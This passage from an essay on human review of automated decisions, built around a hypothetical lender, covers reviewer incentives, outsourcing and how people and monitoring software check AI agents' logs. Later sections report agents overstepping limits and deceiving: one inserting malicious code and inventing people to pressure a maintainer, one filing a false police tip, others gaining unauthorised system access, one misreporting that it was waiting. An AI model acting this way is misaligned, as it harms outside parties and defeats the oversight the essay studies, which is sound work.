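An accuracy target does not necessarily correct this. Unless somebody knows the right answer, a reviewer's accuracy score can only measure how often a second checker agrees with her. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) describes moderators' disputes with these second checkers, which took up time and damaged working relationships. Aapti Institute and GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026) found that moderators with low scores for speed or accuracy can be warned or removed from the job.

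A 95 per cent target would not be safe for the lender even if the second checker were perfect. The lender's system is right 98 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who agreed with every decision without opening a file would score 98 per cent. A reviewer who did the work, caught half of the errors and wrongly disputed 2 per cent of the correct decisions would score about 97 per cent. If the second checker also agreed with everything, the reviewer who always agreed would score 100 per cent. The lender should score wrong and correct decisions separately, which would show that a reviewer who always agrees catches none of the errors.

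Pay can make the pressure worse. TikTok's moderators in Colombia could lose a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary if they reviewed too few videos or returned late from a break. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than forty, many of whom said productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay. One in Tunisia said daily targets had more than doubled in a year and moderators played videos at double or triple speed to keep up. A union campaigning for better conditions may hear mainly from unhappy moderators, but these accounts fit what Chatterjee and colleagues observed.

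An organisation can put the same pressure on its own staff, as Cigna did with monthly scorecards of its doctors' speed. Bringing log review in-house would not help if the lender kept a target for the number of logs reviewed.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language, those moderators' qualifications and training, and indicators of accuracy for automated moderation. It does not require them to publish how long a moderator spends on each item or how many violations moderators miss, which would be the most useful figures.

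### What outsiders know and what they can do

The University of Queensland reports that the Indian moderators judged posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East with limited training, using long guidelines that platforms often treat as trade secrets. The NYU Stern Center found that Facebook had expanded into countries where it had too few moderators who understood the language and culture. A loan reviewer in another country might likewise fail to recognise an applicant's local benefit payment as regular income.

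The outside firm may have little control over any of this. According to UNI Global Union, platforms largely determine the training, review policies, software and performance measures, even though the outsourcing firm employs the moderators. A moderator who thinks a rule is producing bad decisions has to persuade an employer that did not write the rule. The lender's contractor would have the same difficulty if she could talk only to her firm's account manager.

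Clients can also take the work elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that Meta moved its African moderation from Kenya to Ghana after moderators filed lawsuits in Kenya. UNI Global Union describes several cases in which moderators raised concerns or tried to organise and were then threatened with the contract moving to another country. Reviewers who expect this may keep quiet about a fault that would embarrass the client. When the work moves, the client also loses what the previous reviewers had learned about the system's usual mistakes.

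Confidentiality agreements can stop contracted reviewers from telling others what they find. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism says these agreements often threaten harsh penalties for moderators who speak out. In Germany, a moderator's employer suspended him after he testified to parliament about working conditions, and reinstated him only after his union took legal action. A lender needs to protect its applicants' financial details, but if the agreement covers everything the contractor learns, she may be able to tell only the manager whose system is at fault.

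The people who rate the answers of Google's AI products do work that is closer to log review. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate of as many as 12,000 raters across seven to ten contracting firms. According to a news agency report that the sociologist Casilli reproduced in *New Report by AFP*, one of those firms, GlobalLogic, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about differences in pay. The timing does not prove that the complaints led to the dismissals, and the complaints were not about faults in the AI. The remaining raters may still have concluded that it was safer not to complain about anything.

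### Reviewers who pass the work to AI

People paid for their judgement may use a chatbot to do the work. *A Penny for Your Prompts*, by Xu and Malkin (2026), tested how often this happens among paid online survey respondents. In July and August 2025, they recruited about 50 people each on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk for a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use if someone copied the survey's text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI.

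They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. All the participants had approval ratings above 98 per cent from earlier clients, so a high rating did not rule out being flagged. Some of those flagged may have written their own answers in another program and pasted them in, but 38.8 per cent of the Mechanical Turk group said that they had used AI. Xu and Malkin collect other researchers' estimates of AI use among online workers, which are mostly between about 20 and 46 per cent.

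Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When the researchers asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected none, but they had detected it in only four people (8 per cent) in the first group. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4 per cent gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

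Timestamps would not have identified the people who used AI. Their median time across both platforms was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. On a simple comprehension question, 67 per cent of them answered correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the others. Xu and Malkin think some of the AI users had AI write their written answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention.

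These percentages are not estimates for professional reviewers. Survey participants are anonymous and have little to lose, whereas the lender knows its contractor by name and can end her contract. If she only has to press "agree", she can do that faster without AI. She is more tempted to use AI when the lender asks her to write down her reasons, as Colorado's August draft would require for reviews that applicants request. Those reasons are supposed to show that a person thought about the case, but writing them is the part of her work that AI can do most easily.

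AI might well catch more errors than the contractor. In that case the lender should run the AI check itself, measure how well it works and pay the contractor to do something else. If the contractor uses AI secretly, the lender will count her answers as an independent human check, even though they may miss the same errors as its own system. Two reviewers who paste a log into the same chatbot will probably agree, which raises their agreement scores and makes a blind second review look better than it is. An applicant in the EU who asked for human intervention would not have received it, and the contractor might have sent his bank statements to a company that has no agreement with the lender.

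Xu and Malkin collected their data before AI agents that can operate a web browser were widely available. When they later tested three such agents, the agents often disclosed that they were AI and declined to complete surveys meant for people. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend including questions aimed at AI as well as recording keystrokes. A lender could do both, but close monitoring might drive away the experienced reviewers it most wants to hire.

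### The case for outside reviewers

An outside reviewer did not build the system and does not report to the person who did. The Gujarat experiment relied on this kind of independence for its rechecks, which were done by staff from engineering colleges. The rules barred these staff from auditing factories of this type for a fee, so they had no prospective clients to please. The lender could similarly bar the firm that reviews its logs from selling it anything else.

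Outside firms can also supply specialist skills that a deployer needs for only a few hours a week. For example, a firm with ten small lenders as clients could justify employing a full-time expert in the accounts of self-employed applicants, even if no single lender could. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, which quotes a Wired report, says that GlobalLogic required a master's degree or a doctorate for some of its rating work, and that it hired writers and teachers. It also says that GlobalLogic appeared to be using these raters' work to train an AI system to replace them, which would give reviewers who believe it little reason to share everything they know.

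The most obvious advantage of contracted reviewers is that many are available. The lender would need 21 full-time reviewers to read every decision, and an outsourcing firm could probably supply them sooner than the lender could hire them. Teleperformance, which moderates content for many platforms, has 490,000 employees. With more reviewers, more of the people who received wrong decisions have a chance of getting them corrected. But dividing the logs among more reviewers also means that one may see a single misread weekly wage and never learn that twenty colleagues each saw one too, so somebody has to collect their findings and look for patterns.

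### Blame without control

A deployer can benefit from having a reviewer's name in the log even if the reviewer never changes a decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the human operator nearest to the failure, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it.

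One of her main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off cooling water pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and nothing showed that workers had left certain valves closed after a test two days earlier. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the filter whose blockage started the accident, but kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

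Elish also discusses the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the Three Mile Island accident worse, and the Uber driver was there to intervene. Her cases show that an operator can end up with the blame, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often this happens. A log reader is further from the harm than the operators or the driver were, because she sees the decision only after it is made. But the lender's records would show that she agreed with a wrongful refusal, and they might not show that she had six lines of data and no way to reopen the file. By Sterz and colleagues' account, she would not be morally responsible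 for the refusal. Elish's cases suggest that the public, and sometimes the courts, may still hold her responsible.

An outside firm gives a deployer one more party to blame. If the contract makes the firm liable for every error it misses, its safest response is to dispute far more decisions, or to charge more and hope nobody counts the errors it missed. The firm should be responsible for failing to do work it agreed to do, such as reading the files, and the deployer for errors that the files could not have revealed.

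### What the contract would have to grant

The Gujarat experiment supports changing how reviewers are hired and paid, at least when combined with other changes. The argument for the other terms below is based on moderators' accounts and the four conditions for effective oversight.

The reviewer's contract should let her reopen any file she disputes and report a suspected fault to someone outside the team that runs the system. That person should have to reply in writing by a fixed date. She could also have the right to suspend one kind of refusal, such as those of weekly-paid applicants, once she had found three similar errors. A named manager would then have to investigate and decide whether to resume those refusals. A right to stop all lending would be too broad, since about four of her six disputes each month are false alarms.

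She also needs the payslips and bank statements behind each log, the full lending policy, a sample of approvals, the results of appeals, and notice of every change to the model. In the EU, the lender has to list these items in its written instructions, or the firm will have a good reason to withhold them from her.

Reviewers most need protection for unwelcome findings when their contract is about to expire. The lender could offer a two-year fixed term that only the audit committee can end early, and only with written reasons. The confidentiality clause should protect applicants' data but allow the reviewer to speak to regulators. The contract should also specify whether a failure to renew it counts as retaliation, which Colorado's August draft leaves open. A limit on consecutive years is not enough, because under Gujarat's old rules, which had such a limit, auditors still needed other factories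 to hire them.

The lender should pay the reviewer by the hour, including time spent writing up disputes and following up suspicions. Paying per log would encourage her to rush, and paying per dispute would encourage false alarms. Any bonus should be based on independently chosen seeded errors and should count wrongly disputed decisions as well as missed errors. The contract should also state which AI tools she may use and require her to record when she uses them.

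If the reviewer works for a firm, the lender has to make sure these terms apply to her. The lender could pay the firm by the hour and still get rushed reviews if the firm sets its staff a daily quota. The lender should therefore ask to see the targets and bonus rules for the people reading its logs, and let them contact its audit committee directly.

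## Reviewing the logs of AI agents

Even on ideal contract terms, a reviewer can only check what she has time to read and knows how to judge. So far, each of the lender's logs has recorded one decision, which its contractor can review in about 10 minutes. An AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own, can produce hundreds of log entries for a single task.

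Suppose the lender replaces its scoring system with an agent that handles each application from start to finish. The agent reads the documents, queries a credit agency, emails the employer to confirm the salary, updates the customer record and sends the decision. The contractor now has to check all those actions as well as the refusal.

### Errors that no single entry shows

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a log from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. Instead, the agent renamed its own administrator's account in the company chat to "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing downloaded and the account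 still under the wrong name.

Most of these entries would look harmless on their own. Administrators often rename accounts, and waiting makes sense if the right person has received the question. To see the fault, a reader has to notice that the message went to the wrong person and remember this through 81 reports that everything is on hold.

Some of the damage is also outside the agent's own software, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back. Wang and colleagues note that the software around an agent often doesn't record which of the agent's actions have already taken effect elsewhere, and that an agent restored to an earlier point can repeat a payment. If the lender's agent emails the wrong employer about someone's loan application, the log shows that the email was sent but not who read it.

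To find out where such errors begin, Wang and colleagues had an AI model, Claude, read the logs of 95 failed runs and fill in a detailed form for each. In the larger of their two collections, the first error typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through a run, and the failure became visible after a further 67 per cent of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but an agent acted on it in only seven.

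A careful human reader could therefore have found something wrong in most of these logs, though often only by connecting distant entries. For example, the lender's agent might mistake a weekly wage for a monthly one at entry 20, then receive an email from the employer at entry 140 that mentions weekly pay. A contractor who has forgotten entry 20 by then will see nothing wrong with the email.

Readers may also disagree about where a run went wrong. People had already marked the decisive mistake, the step that made failure inevitable, in 88 of the runs. Claude's choice of the first error was within one step of theirs in 66 per cent of the shorter runs but only 45 per cent of the longer ones. Part of this disagreement arises because the first error and the decisive one can be different log entries, but a lender still needs to know which one to fix.

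Wang and colleagues noticed another fault because the same ending kept appearing in the logs. They then counted the cases by searching the text of all the logs. In 26 of 58 runs by one team of agents, a content filter at the company supplying the AI model had cut off the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labellers blamed one of the other agents in 21 of the 25, perhaps because the labelling scheme required them to blame an agent.

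The other percentages are tentative, because nobody has checked a sample of Claude's forms by hand. Every run in the study had failed, so the results don't show how often a reviewer would find an error among ordinary logs.

An agent may also do work that its reviewer couldn't do herself. The contractor, a former underwriter, can recalculate a debt-to-income ratio, but if the agent writes a short program to estimate an applicant's future income, she may be unable to tell whether the program is right. Even specialists use help when they review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand code changes or guide their review. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary is partly checking that summary instead of the agent's work.

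### How long one log takes to read

The log of the agent looking for Alex Turner has 201 entries. Reading it would take about 34 minutes at 10 seconds an entry or 100 minutes at 30 seconds, though both speeds are assumptions. In her 34.7 hours a month, the contractor could read 62 such logs at the faster speed or 20 at the slower one, compared with 208 single decisions. If the other figures stayed the same, her chance of catching at least one error in a month would fall from 88 per cent to 46 per cent at the faster speed or 18 per cent at the slower one.

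She could save time by skipping the 81 turns of waiting, which probably account for about 160 of the entries. The remaining 40 would take her 20 minutes at the slower speed. But she can safely skip a repetitive stretch only if she knows the agent did nothing else during it.

A better shortcut is to start with what the agent changed in the outside world. This log has only two such changes, the renamed account and the misdirected message. A list of them would take a minute to read, and the new account name would stand out at once. The lender's software could list every email sent, record changed and payment made for each application. But the list wouldn't reveal a misread payslip, because the misreading changes nothing outside the agent until the refusal goes out.

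Some logs are too long for anyone to read from start to finish. Wang and colleagues left out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters, each of which would take more than two hours to read at 250 words a minute. They also mention a simulated vending business in which a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. Much of that may be the same text counted repeatedly, but even if only a tenth were new, reading one log would take about 100 hours, nearly three months of the contractor's time.

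### How organisations check agents at work

Many organisations have avoided long logs by letting their agents take only a few steps before a person intervenes. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents that were in use or on trial. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68 per cent said it was at most 10. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their agents, 74 per cent relied on people to check the outputs.

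In most of the systems that the interviews describe, people act before anything irreversible happens. One team's agent recommends repairs to a live computer system, and engineers carry them out. Another agent can examine a live system and write a bug report but cannot change anything. People in these arrangements are in the loop and judge a few steps at a time instead of a 200-entry log.

The survey doesn't show how well these people check. The person who intervenes after 10 steps may be a customer typing the next request, unaware that they are supervising anything. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and described their own systems, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey also closed in October 2025, and deployers may have since let agents take more steps before a person intervenes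 as models improved.

A deployer that lets AI do much more work soon runs short of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI. They reached the target ten months later, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of code changes as AI-written. The developers normally reviewed one another's changes before adding them to the company's software.

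| Share of code changes | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by people without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 changes before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. People commented on about 65 of those 310, up from 39 of the original 100, so they did more substantive review than before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

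The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month while approving twice as many changes without comment. This pattern fits Naito's capacity condition, but it doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a good change may need no comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The AI tools may have made up for the lost human review, or that review may never have caught many serious defects. He and colleagues warn that reversals are a coarse measure, because a defect can cause trouble for months without anyone undoing the change that introduced it. These reviewers were professional engineers who could stop a change before it took effect. The lender's contractor would face the same growth in volume with fewer hours and less power.

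Public code projects show a similar decline among the heaviest users of automation. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations and found that a second person had formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a name that suggests developers running many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already lower than other developers' in early 2024, at about 50 per cent, so agents explain only part of the difference.

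### Who noticed two agents' misconduct, and when

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave agents a security challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real public software project. It invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

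The maintainer didn't work for AISI and had never seen the agent's log. He or she was part of a different system of oversight, in which nobody could add code to the project without a maintainer's approval. That requirement worked even though the agent was trying to deceive the maintainer. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The unsanctioned activity began on Saturday 25 July. AISI's staff found out on the morning of Tuesday 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A reviewer who came in on Tuesday evenings would have arrived after the runs had been stopped.

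Log review was much more useful after the alarm. Over the following hours and days, AISI combined automated scans with expert reading of all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Some of these actions were connected, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public. A reviewer who read only one of those logs would have struggled to see where the accounts came from.

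Routine reading might also have revealed the problem if someone had done it early enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. A reviewer who read five of the 43 logs at random would have had a 71 per cent chance of opening at least one of the nine. AISI concluded that it needed monitoring designed to flag or block actions while a test is running.

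In the other incident, nobody in the affected organisation noticed. On 18 July, Anthropic had its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form, saying it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates to 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

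The police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it. That includes the time Anthropic took to find the submission and the time it took to report it, and only a delay in finding it would be a failure of log review. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and says the cases the company had identified had minimal real-world impact.

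Weekly log review would have been fast enough here. A reviewer who opened this log the following Tuesday could have warned the police within three days, before a detective spent time on the tip. But she would have had to understand the log well enough to ask whose form the model had submitted. The model's task was to do things on web pages, so a submitted form would otherwise look like a success. To learn whether a detective had acted on the tip, she would have needed the site's own records, because the log couldn't show it.

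### Software that chooses which logs people read

The common way to handle long logs is to use a monitor, which is software that reads every log and passes a few to people. Pan and colleagues describe teams that have an AI model score its confidence in each of the agent's outputs, then send experts the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest.

Some evidence suggests that software suits this work. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to identify which safeguards could have caught the error in each failed run. The model listed human review for 33 per cent of the runs, and for 74 per cent it listed an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents had ignored. But nobody reran the agents with these safeguards in place, and an AI model's assessment of human reviewers is weak evidence about them.

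A monitor changes the contractor's job from searching for rare mistakes to checking whether flagged logs contain real errors. Suppose the lender's agent handles 20,000 applications a month and makes a serious error in 400. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the errors and 1 per cent of the sound logs would send her 516 logs, 320 of which contain real errors.

She would also have only four minutes for each flag, about the time Cigna's dashboards allowed for a prior authorization. She couldn't read a 200-entry log in that time, so she would read the monitor's explanation and the few entries it cited. If the explanation left out the employer's email at entry 140, she might dismiss a correct flag. The lender could shorten the queue by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would miss more errors.

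The results of *Level Up!* do not support the idea that reviewing with AI removes the difficulties software developers face because of the volume of AI-written code. It found that 25 per cent of developers used AI to decide which changes within their reviews deserved attention, and 13 per cent used it to choose between reviews. Interviews suggested that developers were turning to AI because they had too much to review, so the tools may help but not be enough.

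A monitor can miss something important, as Anthropic found when it searched its own records. In July 2026, the company scanned about 141,000 logs of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to gather the logs, and that the agent had missed a set of them. Staff discovered the omission in August while preparing logs for METR, an outside evaluator. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January.

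The mistake was leaving some logs out of the scan, so a more perceptive monitor wouldn't have helped. The omission was discovered because an outsider was due to see the records. Preparing files for an outside reviewer might help the lender in a similar way, even before she reads them, if it forces staff to check that they have them all.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million logs. Simple software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent. At 10 minutes each, one full-time reviewer would need about 800 years to read the flagged logs. Claude reviewed them instead, and the search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

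The search caught all four known incidents, which worked like seeded errors. This is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16. Claude was also reviewing the actions of Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

The lender would need its contractor to read some unflagged logs too. If she reads only flagged ones, she can't tell whether the monitor has missed 80 errors or 800, because her queue will contain the same 320 real errors either way. If she spent a fifth of her time on a random sample of unflagged logs, she could read 12 a month at 34 minutes each. Even if she recognised every error she read, she would find a missed one about every 20 months if the monitor had missed 80, and every two months if it had missed 800, so the check would be slow and rough.

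However, a reviewer who reads a few hundred random logs would almost certainly miss four incidents among 481 million. The lender would have to block the agent from taking rare and serious actions, such as deleting customer records, or, as Ghanem recommends, require a person to approve them first.

A quicker sample would test for the omission that Anthropic discovered. The lender could pick 300 applications at random from its customer database and check that the monitor had scanned the log of each one. Each check takes seconds because nobody has to read the log. If the monitor had been skipping 1 per cent of the logs, the lender would have a 95 per cent chance of finding out. The lender can't draw the sample from the monitor's own records, because they would leave out the logs it skipped.

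Agents can sometimes evade monitors, so the absence of flags is weaker evidence about a capable agent than about a simple scoring system.

Flags can also arrive when a part-time reviewer isn't working. AISI limited the damage because its staff were at work when the alert came and had the power to stop every run. An outside firm with reviewers on duty day and night could respond sooner than a part-time employee, if the lender lets them pause the agent without asking permission.
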